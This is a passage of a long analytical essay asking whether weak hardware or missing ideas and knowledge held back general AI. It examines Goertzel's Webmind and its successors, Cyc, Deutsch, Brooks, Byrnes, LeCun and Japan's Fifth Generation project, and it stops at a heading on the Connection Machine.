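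Nobody built a general AI on the machines of 2002. This doesn't refute Voss, because his condition, "given the right design," can excuse any failure, but it does mean that his confidence was worth little as a forecast. Voss, one of the few people then looking for a general design, also complained that neural network research concentrated too heavily on back-propagation, a procedure that works out how much each setting in a network contributed to an error and adjusts the settings accordingly. Back-propagation, already well known in 2002, was later used to train the large language models, the most general systems so far. Voss may have underrated it partly because the computers of the time could train only small networks, which gave little hint of what larger ones would do.

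### Webmind

Goertzel's own systems provide a longer test because he has worked on the same basic ideas since the early 1990s. His first prototype, in 1994, did little except use up the computer's memory. He later said he had wondered whether the problem was a lack of scale or something fundamental in the approach.

Ben Goertzel also looked for bigger machines. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript he wrote with his father Ted, recounts that the University of Nevada acquired a Cray supercomputer while he taught there. The Cray was fast and easy to use, but it was good at applying the same operation to many numbers at once, and he wanted to run thousands of different processes. Later he got access to a Connection Machine, which suited the design better but was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of good workstations. He had no time to program it himself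 and no money to hire people who could. The obstacle was therefore partly a shortage of labour, which a faster Connection Machine would not have fixed.

By the mid-1990s, networks of ordinary PCs were overtaking the supercomputers, and Goertzel designed his next system for them. He began writing it in April 1997, and the company received its first funding in early 1998. At its peak, the AI team had 50 scientists and engineers in a company of 130.

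The program was a large population of small interacting agents. Nodes stood for things such as texts, concepts and trends, and links stood for relations between them. Other agents, called wanderers, moved among the nodes, comparing them and building new links. By 2001 there were about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link. To ration computing power, the program gave each node an importance score, based partly on how active and useful it had recently been. Nodes with higher scores got more processor time and passed some of their importance to linked nodes.

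The team soon found that a small collection of agents would not be very intelligent. They thought they needed billions, spread over many machines, and making the machines work together was a big job in itself. One computer wasn't enough because even at 20 bytes a link, two billion links fill 40 gigabytes, and a program on a standard PC processor of the time could use at most 4. In 1999 the agents grew too complex for the code, and engineers in Brazil rewrote the core from scratch.

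Version 0.5, at the start of 2001, was the first in which all the parts ran together, with millions of nodes and billions of links. Goertzel reports that it was "hundreds of times too slow to even seriously teach" and that its behaviour depended on hundreds of interacting parameters, such as how speculative its reasoning should be. Each experiment took so long that the team could not run enough of them to find good values for these parameters.

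This is the best evidence for Goertzel's 2012 argument, since he described the problem while it was happening. But rough arithmetic suggests that slow computers were only part of the problem. Suppose there were 200 parameters, each with three sensible values, and one trial took a week. Trying each value of each parameter in turn would take 600 weeks, or eleven and a half years. A computer a hundred times as fast would cut that to six weeks. The parameters interacted, however, and 200 parameters form 19,900 pairs, each with nine combinations of values. Testing all the pairs would take about 179,000 trials, or 34 years even on the faster computer.

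Real engineers would search more cleverly than that, but the difficulty of tuning by trial and error still grows much faster than the number of parameters, and a whole-mind system made of many different methods has a lot of them. Neural networks have far more, but back-propagation adjusts nearly all of them automatically. Webmind lacked both a faster computer and a comparable way of tuning all its parts at once.

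Goertzel expected to solve the speed problem with better software. The system had over 750,000 lines of Java, and one of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most important part in about 5,000 lines of C, which runs faster. Goertzel thought this and similar changes would make the system several orders of magnitude faster. If so, the machines of 2001 would have been just about adequate, as he said. With new funding, he expected to finish a first version in 18 to 24 months. He thought a version about as intelligent as a person might follow within a couple of years, and one much more intelligent than people a few years after that.

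The company closed before anyone could find out whether the faster version worked. It had a program that predicted financial markets partly from the news, and another that sorted documents into categories. According to Goertzel, the second was 98% accurate and rival products were 40 to 60% accurate, but he gives no details of the comparison. Both programs used pieces of the main system, which was too slow for most products, and neither was evidence of general intelligence. The team had also planned to teach "Baby Webmind" language by letting it act in a simple simulated world of files and folders, but had not got this working.

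Goertzel blamed the company's failure on bad luck, poor marketing, the lack of an attractive product and funding that only ever covered a short period. He barely mentioned weak computers in his account. He wished he had started with enough money for five years. He wrote that there "wasn't really any way to speed up" the research itself, because the team had to go down several dead ends before finding the design.

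One of the abandoned approaches may have failed because it was tried at too small a scale. Goertzel's team had tried to get the system to learn language purely by extracting patterns from texts. When that didn't work well, they turned to databases of rules that linguists had written by hand. Language models now learn by extracting patterns from texts, with vastly more text and computing power. The team used different methods, which might have failed at any scale. But giving up a promising approach before the hardware can support it is the kind of mistake one would expect if weak hardware makes it hard to tell which ideas are good.

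### From Novamente to Hyperon

Goertzel and several of his colleagues then built a successor, Novamente. It kept Webmind's ideas about the mind but stored its knowledge in a tidier form called the Atomspace, a network in which a link can join more than two nodes and can also point to another link. Representing the sentence "Anna doubts that cats can swim" requires a link that points to another link, because Anna doubts a relation between cats and swimming.

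Webmind went through its agents one by one and let each carry out its own functions. Novamente instead went through the cognitive processes, such as reasoning, and let each work on the shared Atomspace. Goertzel and colleagues attribute the change to hardware. They explain that Webmind's arrangement would suit a computer with a great many independent processors, but Novamente's had a better chance of running efficiently on an ordinary computer, which keeps its memory separate from its processor.

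Novamente's results were modest. It led to research papers and some limited practical uses, mainly in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 the team released much of the code publicly as OpenCog, and volunteers and other researchers began to extend it. One of them, Linas Vepstas, wrote a tool for finding patterns in the Atomspace, and the tool grew into a programming system of its own.

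OpenCog then ran into trouble with scale and ease of use. Two developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, connected it to Torch, a software library for neural networks, hoping to combine learning from raw data with logical reasoning. The combination was inefficient because OpenCog was considerably slower than Torch, especially when Torch ran on graphics chips.

A gloomy review of OpenCog's first ten years recalled that a 2011 timeline had promised human-level AI by 2019–2021. The review put some of the blame on hardware, since the learning components never ran on machines powerful enough for more than toy problems. But it also said that the Atomspace spread poorly over many machines and that the developers never properly joined it to the other components. In a short, friendly reply, Vepstas (2019) said he was on the same wavelength as the reviewer, though this doesn't commit him to every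 detail. The review suggests that even people who took the lack of computing power seriously did not think it explained everything.

Around 2020 the developers decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch under the name Hyperon. Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored as pieces of the network, so a program can examine and rewrite its own rules. Goertzel had once decided that serious AI researchers should resist inventing languages because, he said, too many of them realized after 30 years that they had spent their careers on the language instead of the AI. He argues that MeTTa is different because the team has already built prototypes in other languages and knows what it needs.

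In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, released a first test version of Hyperon. Goertzel said that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now "extremely fast and scalable", though the system needed more work. The announcement contains no speed measurements or reports of general abilities. It describes Hyperon as a place to experiment with building general AI, whereas Webmind, 28 years earlier, was meant to be a general AI itself. In a 2026 debate that Liron Shapira published as *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*, Goertzel gave 2029 as his date for general AI.

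### Did the threshold move?

Goertzel described hardware as barely adequate in 2001 and as still the main obstacle in 2012, and in 2023 he said that the technology of Webmind's time had "proved inadequate". The amount he thought necessary seems to have kept rising, but the statements conflict less than they appear to, because the 2012 complaint was about experiments and the 2023 remark was about systems made of agents spread over many computers, an approach Novamente gave up. Still, he called the hardware adequate while he was seeking money to finish the system, and inadequate once the attempt had failed. He supported neither judgement with a calculation that others could check.

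His figures for version 0.5 allow a rough estimate. Suppose "hundreds of times too slow" means 300 times. If the speed of affordable computers doubled every year, as Moravec thought it did in the 1990s, the gap would have closed in just over eight years, by about 2009. If it doubled every two years, the gap would have closed by about 2017. So even the slow Java version should have become teachable sometime between 2009 and 2017, with no improvement to the software. Goertzel and his colleagues worked on OpenCog throughout that period, and at the end of it they decided that they had to start again because the software didn't scale.

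This counts against the simple claim that whole-mind systems needed only faster machines. Either the later systems needed much more computing power than Webmind, or they lacked something besides computing power, and both may well be true. A system that is fast enough to be taught can still learn badly, and its builders may respond by adding parts that make it slow again.

Goertzel has a good technical reply. From the mid-2000s, single processors gained speed slowly, and most of the extra computing power came from doing many operations at once. Graphics chips, the extreme case, are excellent for neural networks, which repeat the same simple arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, but poor for a program that follows links from one part of a network to another. The hardware therefore improved much more for Goertzel's rivals than for him, and the doubling times above overstate how fast the machines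 he could use improved. He has been looking for hardware that avoids this problem, and Goertzel and colleagues mention a chip under development that puts processors inside the memory.

That reply changes the claim, however. It implies that the computers were the wrong kind for this design, but that another design could use them. In the 1990s, Goertzel and Goertzel thought that standard computers were badly suited to neural networks too, and that researchers had succeeded anyway by adapting their programs. They called this a tribute to the soundness of the underlying ideas. By the same standard, the fact that Webmind and its successors adapted less successfully counts against them.

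### Little money and few people

The best defence of Goertzel is that his projects were always small. Webmind had 50 researchers and engineers only at its peak, and lasted about four years. OpenCog relied heavily on volunteers. According to the correspondent whose review he endorsed, Vepstas compared AI research to astronomy, where anyone can look at the sky through binoculars but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope. Goertzel has joked that if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin, Hyperon would be far better funded.

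This defence is sound but limited. The companies that trained large language models spent far more than any whole-mind project, so nobody knows what Goertzel's design would do with similar resources. Limited resources also shaped the design. Goertzel and colleagues write that OpenCog came from a time when researchers lacked the hardware and data for rapid experiments, so progress depended mainly on conceptual thinking. Goertzel developed his theory of the mind from philosophy and psychology over several books before he had a machine that could test it. A theory developed for years with so little correction from experiments could easily contain serious mistakes.

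But small budgets don't fully explain why Goertzel's results differ from those of others, because neural network researchers weren't well funded before 2012 either. The Toronto group won its image-recognition contest with three people and two graphics chips meant for video games, and the large sums came afterwards. They could do this because a neural network that only recognises pictures is useful and easy to compare with its competitors. If Goertzel is right that the parts of a mind show their value only when they work together, a whole-mind project can't produce a similarly small, convincing success.

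That explains why such projects struggled to raise money, but it also leaves outsiders with little reason to believe in them. In April 2001 Goertzel described Webmind as a thinking machine, three-quarters finished. A funder could not tell whether the last quarter needed more computers, more programmers or a different theory of the mind, and it isn't clear that Goertzel could either.

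## The case that ideas or knowledge were missing

Many people who built AI programs in the twentieth century doubted that faster computers would have helped them much. They disagreed about what was missing, and later events have supported some of their answers more than others.

### Programs nobody could write

The Dartmouth proposal treated programming as a bigger obstacle than hardware, and its four proposers knew the hardware well. Nathaniel Rochester had worked on the design of the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use, and Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. The proposal based the summer's work on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If that was true, the main job was to find those descriptions.

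McCarthy and colleagues also saw why speed alone would not be enough. A program can solve a well-defined problem by trying every possible answer in order, but they called this inefficient and wanted a theory of how large a calculation has to be. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps with ten choices at each, which gives 10^20 possible answers. A machine a million times faster can search only six steps deeper in the same time. A program that can rule out eight of the ten choices at every step has 2^20 answers left, or about a million, which is about 10^14 times fewer.

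According to the abstract of a *Strachey Lecture* (2018) at Oxford, Alan Turing thought in 1950 that sixty people working for fifty years could program a computer as fast as those of the time to have human-level intelligence. That is 3,000 person-years, assuming no wasted work. The abstract adds that researchers had since spent orders of magnitude more effort and were still not close. By 2018 they also had computers many millions of times faster than Turing's, so more labour and faster computers had not been enough.

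Turing's assumption about waste is the weak point, because most research programs fail and, as Moravec argued, finding the good ones takes machine time. Brooks (2018) concluded more modestly from the long failure that researchers had been hard-working and often brilliant, and that the goal was simply very hard.

### A million missing facts

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that programs failed because they knew too little. Feigenbaum, at Stanford, had helped build Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat was leading Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could use. Their Knowledge Principle holds that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of what it knows about that task. They even suggested that intelligence needed no reasoning methods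 beyond those already known.

Dendral was their main example. The table shows how many structures it had to consider for one molecule, with the formula C20H43N, as the program's builders added knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
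| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that 43 million processors working in parallel might give the same speedup by 1995, but that in 1965 one could just ask chemists how they did it. The example slightly overstates their case, because NMR is a separate measurement of the sample, so the last step adds new data as well as a new rule. But the processors would not really have replaced the chemists, because a program that could quickly list all 43 million structures would still need chemistry to tell which one fits the measurements.

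A lack of facts is a different problem from a lack of speed. The rules of chess contain everything that matters in the game, so a program with no stored openings could find good ones by searching for long enough. But the rules of English are not enough to interpret two sentences from the paper, "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen". A program also needs the rough sizes of boxes and pens to work out that the first pen is an enclosure and the second a writing tool. The paper also describes a hypothetical medical program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. A faster processor would not help, because the program lacks the information that cars don't catch diseases.

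Lenat's best evidence came from Eurisko, a program that tried to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. It ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields. Lenat had expected processor time to be its final limit, but he and Feigenbaum concluded that the program needed a large part of "consensus reality", their name for the things everybody knows.

This deserves some weight because it went against the expectation of Eurisko's builder. But the experiment was smaller than it sounds, since three thousand hours at 1 MIPS is about 10^13 instructions, which the 500 MIPS machines Moravec described in 1998 could execute in six hours. Also, no one gave Eurisko the missing knowledge to see whether it would then go further.

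The paper grants that speed can be enough when the target stays fixed, as in beating every human at chess or understanding speech in real time. But it argues that as problems get harder, faster hardware divides the search time by a constant, while knowledge can slow how fast that time grows. Eleven years later, Moravec used chess and speech among his main examples. The two sides therefore disagreed less about those fields than about whether the rest of intelligence resembled them.

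Lenat and Feigenbaum thought they could supply the missing knowledge by hand. They expected under a million frames, each a bundle of facts about one thing, to bring a significant improvement, and they estimated that the work would take 200 person-years and $50 million over about a decade. The number of frames was based partly on Minsky's guess that a person stores four lasting memories an hour while growing up, or 800,000 over the 200,000 hours to age 21. They expected that once the program had enough knowledge, it would learn faster by reading and later make discoveries of its own.

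By 1995 the Cyc team had put in a person-century of work and entered about a million common-sense statements (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*), but the expected acceleration did not follow.

The 1990s provide some evidence for the knowledge view. By Moravec's figures, ordinary AI machines became a thousand times faster between 1990 and 2000. Yet Feigenbaum (2003) reported that language programs had superb models of grammar but lagged in understanding, and that vision programs did well only in situations where people could spell out the context for them. If speed had been the main obstacle to common sense, a thousandfold increase should have produced some visible improvement. Moravec could reply that the faster machines, at 1,000 MIPS, still had only a hundred-thousandth of the computing power he thought a mind needed.

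### Text from other people's computers

Language models later acquired a huge stock of knowledge, though not in the way Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of Cyc's million statements amounts to ten words, GPT-3 had about 30,000 times as much material.

Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a broadly capable program needs to know an enormous amount. But they thought learning would be ineffective until people had entered a large "seed" of knowledge by hand, and they mocked researchers who hoped to avoid this work. One hope they listed was "If only our neural net were big enough." GPT-3 is a big neural net that started from random settings, without a hand-entered seed.

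Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At one operation per instruction, a 1,000 MIPS supercomputer of 1990 would have needed about ten million years to do the same computation. But even with a modern data centre, nobody in 1990 could have trained GPT-3, because most of the text it was trained on did not exist in digital form.

This makes it hard to explain the history of AI by hardware alone, because text and computing power became plentiful together, partly for the same reason. In Moravec's account, cheap small machines kept AI researchers at 1 MIPS. Millions of people outside AI also used such machines to write the text that language models later learned from. A chart of AI improving as computing got cheaper therefore can't separate the effect of the researchers' faster machines from the effect of having more text.

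Games are a partial exception. A program can generate its own data by playing against itself, so more computing power can directly produce more experience. Self-play can't supply the everyday facts that a program needs to read a newspaper.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also identified a possible gap in text, since writers leave out what their readers already know. Lenat's team therefore went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, writing down what the writer had assumed readers knew. For example, if people burn coke to turn ore into metal, the metal must be worth more than either the coke or the ore. Language models can answer many questions of this sort, so they seem to learn a good deal from large amounts of text that few sentences state outright. It is less clear that they can learn everything a general AI would need this way.

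### Deutsch and the missing theory

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the field had plenty of theories and too few facts. The physicist David Deutsch took nearly the opposite view in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*. He was certain that general AI was possible, because the brain is a physical object and a universal computer can in principle simulate any physical object. He says he proved the claim about simulation in the 1980s. Yet he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. In a text posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he says that nobody was any better at programming a general AI than Turing would have been.

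Deutsch thought the missing piece was a theory of how minds create new explanations. Programmers normally begin by specifying what a program should produce, but they can't specify an explanation that nobody has thought of yet. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Creative blocks*, he argues that the ability to create explanations is qualitatively different from everything else a computer does. He also denied that a program could gain this ability by induction, or generalising from past examples. If he was right, faster machines would have made little difference.

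Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) credited the essay with some insights. A reader in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, another LessWrong discussion, objected that probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, had been an important advance. Another reader, in *Creative blocks*, argued that creativity must involve some form of search, guided by experience with similar problems, and that AI needed better algorithms for searching and learning. If so, computing power still matters, because searching uses a lot of it. Goertzel replied by blaming weak hardware, as described above.

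Deutsch's claim of no progress looks much weaker now than in 2012. Language models learn by generalising from examples, the method he rejected, and they are far more general than any program of that time. Deutsch could answer that they still don't create new explanations. But if nothing short of a full mind counts as progress, his claim is nearly impossible to test.

### Brooks's four possibilities

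Brooks was more cautious in his 2001 *Nature* article. Besides wrong settings and too little computing power, he considered two other reasons why models of living things fell short. The models might be too simple, with all the right ideas but too few parts joined together, or they might lack something "fundamental and currently unimagined".

He thought wrong settings and too little complexity were unlikely explanations. He took computing power more seriously, because Deep Blue had just shown how much difference it could make, but he gave most space to the unimagined ingredient. He compared the situation to a physics simulation whose programmers don't know about mass. Their simulated objects would seem to fall correctly but would behave wrongly when they collided, and a faster computer would only calculate the wrong collisions in finer detail.

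In *Beyond Computation*, Brooks (2002) adopted the working hypothesis that an ingredient was missing. He compared researchers to the astronomers of Kepler's time, who could describe how the planets moved but could not predict their motion well until they had calculus.

In the 2001 article, Brooks also predicted what would follow from each explanation. If the trouble was settings, complexity or computing power, great progress would follow as soon as someone stumbled on the remedy, and the details would not particularly surprise anyone. If a principle was missing, researchers would need a new way of thinking. He suggested that recognising objects in general, which no vision system could then do well, might depend on such a principle.

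Neural networks became good at recognising objects around 2012, with more layers, more example pictures and more computing power. A researcher from 2001 would have understood nearly all of the methods. For vision, then, the explanations that Brooks thought unlikely fit what happened better than the one he preferred.

He could fairly reply, as he wrote, that the missing idea need not be a shock, and that a good late nineteenth-century mathematician could have learned the idea of computation in a few days. The transformer, the network design used in most language models, might be such an idea. But it dates from 2017, five years after the breakthrough in vision, so it can't explain that success.

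### Byrnes and the brain's method

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains learn in order to make future AI safe, holds one of the boldest current versions of this view. In *Foom and doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will discover a method much more like the brain's that needs very little computing power. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run a mind at human level and speed, and also train it from scratch. He estimates that this training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022.

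If Byrnes is right, powerful enough hardware has existed since around 2005, when the fastest supercomputer reached roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, the speed of a 2025 gaming chip. The failures of the last twenty years would then be due to missing ideas, at least for anyone who could use such a supercomputer.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning procedure. The design has to fit in the genome, which is small. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with brains of this design, which nobody redesigned for each job. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found and that language models lack.

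The existence of brains shows that a better method is possible, but not how hard it is to find or how well it would run on a gaming chip. One reader objected that a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes's figure depends on his view that the brain does much less useful computation than such counts suggest, and he leaves the defence of that view to other writing.

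He attributes the recent success of language models to skillful imitation of human writing, which quickly gives them powerful abilities but naturally limits them to what people already know. Companies push further with more computing power and a great deal of engineering for particular tasks. People can learn new tasks without that engineering. For example, someone given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot becomes much better at using it within hours.

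Defenders of scale have several answers, some of which readers gave in comments below the essay. One reader pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer now match it without doing much better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another replied that these architectures may all share the same limitation.

A better objection is that language models can find solutions that no person has written down. Developers can also train them on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as formal proofs, and reward them for success. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of general AI even with this kind of training, but he says he won't argue for that in the essay. His example of what they will never do is found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without any human help, which, as a reader noted, most people couldn't do either.

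In another reply, a commenter accepts that a new method may be coming but argues that cheap computing would help explain why. The commenter estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many more groups could then afford experiments on that scale. So researchers may need a lot of computing power to find the method, even if the finished method needs little. This seems the best reason to think that limited hardware may have slowed progress before 2012 even if Byrnes's view is correct.

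### LeCun and the limits of text

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. In March 2026, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he said language models were becoming really good at writing code but were "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He was less absolute in June, when he called better language models one possible path, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

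LeCun attributes chatbots' success to their ability to handle sequences of symbols, such as computer code and exam answers, but the physical world is messier. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued at a conference in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

Yann LeCun wants to build world models, which learn from video and other sensor data, predict what will happen next, and use the predictions to choose actions. They don't predict every detail. Given video of a glass falling off a table, a model needs to predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) identifies his preferred design as V-JEPA, which builds its internal picture of the world from videos and spatial data.

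LeCun's argument partly repeats Lenat and Feigenbaum's. He also thinks AI programs lack everyday knowledge, but he expects them to get it by watching video rather than from an encyclopedia. He thinks the industry uses its computing power on the wrong method, but he doesn't argue that computing power is unimportant. Learning from video, which contains far more raw data than text, would itself take a lot of computing, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion.

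Defenders of scale can point out that, by METR's measure described earlier, language models keep completing longer tasks. LeCun has no comparable record yet for world models, and in March he gave no date for the first one. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, has argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to win in the end. But a method can improve for years and still hit a limit, so the results so far don't refute LeCun's prediction about human-level intelligence.

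### What should happen if ideas were missing

If ideas were the main obstacle, faster machines should do little to make old methods more capable. A reasoning program from 1985 should finish sooner on a modern computer but show little more understanding. The right idea should also prove useful on a modest machine. Dendral did so in chemistry. LeCun's convolutional network, a design from the late 1980s that looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, did so by reading handwritten digits on the computers of the time.

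If knowledge was the main obstacle, adding facts or training data should help more than adding speed. A slow program that knows a lot should beat a fast one that knows little, if it has time to finish. If hardware was the main obstacle, the same method should improve steadily as machines get faster, as happened with chess search.

The prediction about modest machines should be treated with caution, because some methods greatly outperform their rivals only with a lot of computing power. LeCun's network could read digits in the 1980s, but a network of the same general design did not win the image-recognition contest until 2012, with many more training examples and far faster chips. Anyone who judged the design by its early results would have badly underestimated it.

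Byrnes expects the same difficulty with his brain-like method. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that started with random moves and learned chess and Go by playing against itself, using thousands of specialised chips for its training games. He thinks a brain-like program would look unimpressive for most of its development, so we could learn little about its prospects from weak results on a small computer. Success on a modest machine is therefore good evidence that an idea was missing, but failure could mean either that the idea is bad or that the machine is too small.

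## Four projects as tests

Nobody can rerun the 1970s with better computers, but two kinds of historical case can serve as rough substitutes. In the first, a group got much more computing power than other groups, or a very different kind of computer, while ideas about AI stayed roughly the same. If weak machines were the obstacle, that group's programs should soon have done things that other people's could not. In the second, a group kept one design for decades while ordinary computers became thousands of times faster. If the design lacked only speed, it should have become more capable as the machines improved.

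Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American company Thinking Machines, which built the Connection Machine, tried to supply the hardware. Soar and Cyc kept their designs. None of the four projects led to general AI, so the useful evidence is which obstacles their builders blamed and what happened once they had dealt with them.

### A Japanese computer for logic

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to build what it called a fifth-generation computer. Earlier generations had differed in their parts, from vacuum tubes to chips, but the fifth was to work in a new way. According to two Japanese insiders cited by Kahaner (1993) in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, Japan had caught up with foreign computer makers and now wanted to contribute technology of its own. Creative Computing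 (1984) quotes the planners as also hoping that the project would give Japan bargaining power.

The planners blamed the design of computers. Nearly all computers fetched and carried out one instruction at a time, which suits arithmetic. They thought reasoning with a large store of knowledge needed many processors working at once, in a machine based on logic. They aimed for a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS).

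A logical inference is roughly one use of a rule or fact. For example, a rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To confirm that Anna is Carl's grandparent, a program uses the rule once and looks up two facts, which makes three inferences. Programmers of the 1980s usually estimated that an ordinary computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference. Even the bottom of the target range therefore required at least 10,000 MIPS, at a time when a typical AI laboratory had about 1 MIPS.

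The project took eleven years instead of the planned ten. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the cost as 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, and says it employed around 100 young engineers. For comparison, Lenat and Feigenbaum thought $50 million would pay for the knowledge they believed AI was missing.

ICOT started with Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and built workstations to run it. When a rule leads nowhere, Prolog goes back and tries another, which is convenient for solving problems but hard to divide among many processors. ICOT therefore designed a new language, KL1, in which the program picks one suitable rule and sticks with it. This made the parallel machines possible but removed Prolog's automatic search, so programmers who needed search had to write it themselves.

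ICOT's machines were working by 1992. In the final evaluations, Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* credits ICOT with reaching its main concrete target of 100 million LIPS. A year later, Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe reported a measured 150 million. Tärnlund's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* agrees that the machines passed the target but cautions that these may not be quite the same as the original LIPS. One likely reason is that a step in KL1 does less than a step in Prolog, because the program never has to prepare for going back. Even allowing generously for that difference, ICOT had built one of the fastest machines in the world for this kind of program.

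### What the speed bought

ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* lists programs for legal reasoning, genetic data, language and automatically writing software. According to Feigenbaum and Shrobe, these never got beyond demonstrations, and the Japanese computer makers that had lent staff to the project became disenchanted. Similar programs were already running on ordinary computers elsewhere. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged the project an outstanding scientific success with close to zero economic impact, which he thought normal for basic research.

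The praise in these evaluations needs discounting. Uchida and Fuchi, two of ICOT's leaders, say in their *Preface* to the collection that they invited foreign researchers who had worked with the institute. Bibel says that he had followed the project with sympathy from the beginning. Criticism from such people carries more weight than their praise. Gallaire had directed a European laboratory with much the same approach. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he writes that he had never believed in the grand plan, but had expected to see somebody using the technology by the end and found little sign of it.

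Gallaire also noticed that some of the new results came from new ideas, but more came from the power of parallel machines. His example of a result that came from computing power was ICOT's theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. It used a known method that had been too slow to be practical on ordinary computers. The prover is the project's clearest example of better hardware making a program more capable. On a machine with 256 processors, it settled several open questions about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables where each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column.

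Other programs soon solved further quasigroup problems more efficiently, and the prover's developers later attributed the difference to a method their prover lacked. The rival programs used each entry in the table to rule out entries elsewhere, much as a person does in a sudoku. The fast machine reached the results first, but a better method then made much of its speed unnecessary. Both sides of the dispute can cite this case, and it involves a narrow task where everything a program needs to know fits on a page.

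ICOT reported that its programs ran several dozen to several hundred times as fast in parallel as on one processor. Warren writes that by 1992 advanced ordinary processors equalled or beat ICOT's own workstations. A researcher at ICOT therefore had perhaps a hundred times as much computing power as someone elsewhere with a good workstation. At Moravec's rate of one doubling a year, that is a lead of about seven years. If computing power set the pace, ICOT's broader applications in 1992 should have looked like other people's programs from 1999. Some of its theorem proving arguably did, but its work on law and language didn't. Reasoning programs from 1999 were not very impressive either, so the prediction was easy to meet.

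The lead was also very short. ICOT designed the parallel machines, their language and their operating system before it could do much with them. Bibel says that the software in KL1 took about two and a half years, and the operating system alone came to some 133,000 lines. He defends this order of work because nobody could show what the approach was worth without finishing the machines, but Warren thought ICOT had perhaps put too much effort into hardware and operating systems and too little into the knowledge-processing software that was the project's purpose. In his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Keith Clark urged ICOT to develop more applications, including one large enough to persuade sceptics.

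Custom hardware caused two further problems. One was that ordinary computers caught up. Stickel (1992) explains in *Report on ICOT* that the makers of a specialised processor spread its development costs over few buyers, while sales of a mass-market processor pay for making it faster, even at jobs that don't suit it. According to Bell, a leading computer designer, workstation processors became 100 times as powerful between 1982 and 1992, or about ten times every five years. At that rate, a team that needs five years to build a specialised machine must aim for ten times the speed of current ordinary computers just to match those available when it finishes. Stickel also notes that ICOT failed to solve "the AI problem", but that everyone else had failed too.

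The other problem was that few people could take part. ICOT gave its software away, but according to Kahaner's summary, anyone who wanted to run the large programs needed one of ICOT's own machines. Rare hardware gives each researcher more computing power, but fewer researchers can use it, and Moravec conceded to Hanson that progress takes trial and error by many people.

Tick (1992) says in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers called the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. If they were right, the applications should have flourished once such speeds became cheap. They are cheap now, since a good Prolog system on a current desktop computer with several processors does at least 100 million inferences a second. Logic programs have found uses, but nothing like general AI has come out of them. This is stronger evidence against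 the planners' diagnosis than anything that happened before 1993.

It is less clear how much the project shows about minds. Goertzel called it the only significant attempt to put all the pieces of AI together, and said that it failed because it lacked a theory of mind. But Ueda, who helped design the project's language, describes the technical goal in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018) as running knowledge processing on parallel computers. By that description, ICOT set out to build the computer and left the mind for later. Duch, who used the project in 1998 to argue that speed was not enough, was right about that much, because the Japanese engineers never had a complete design for a mind to run on their fast machine.

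### The Connection Machine

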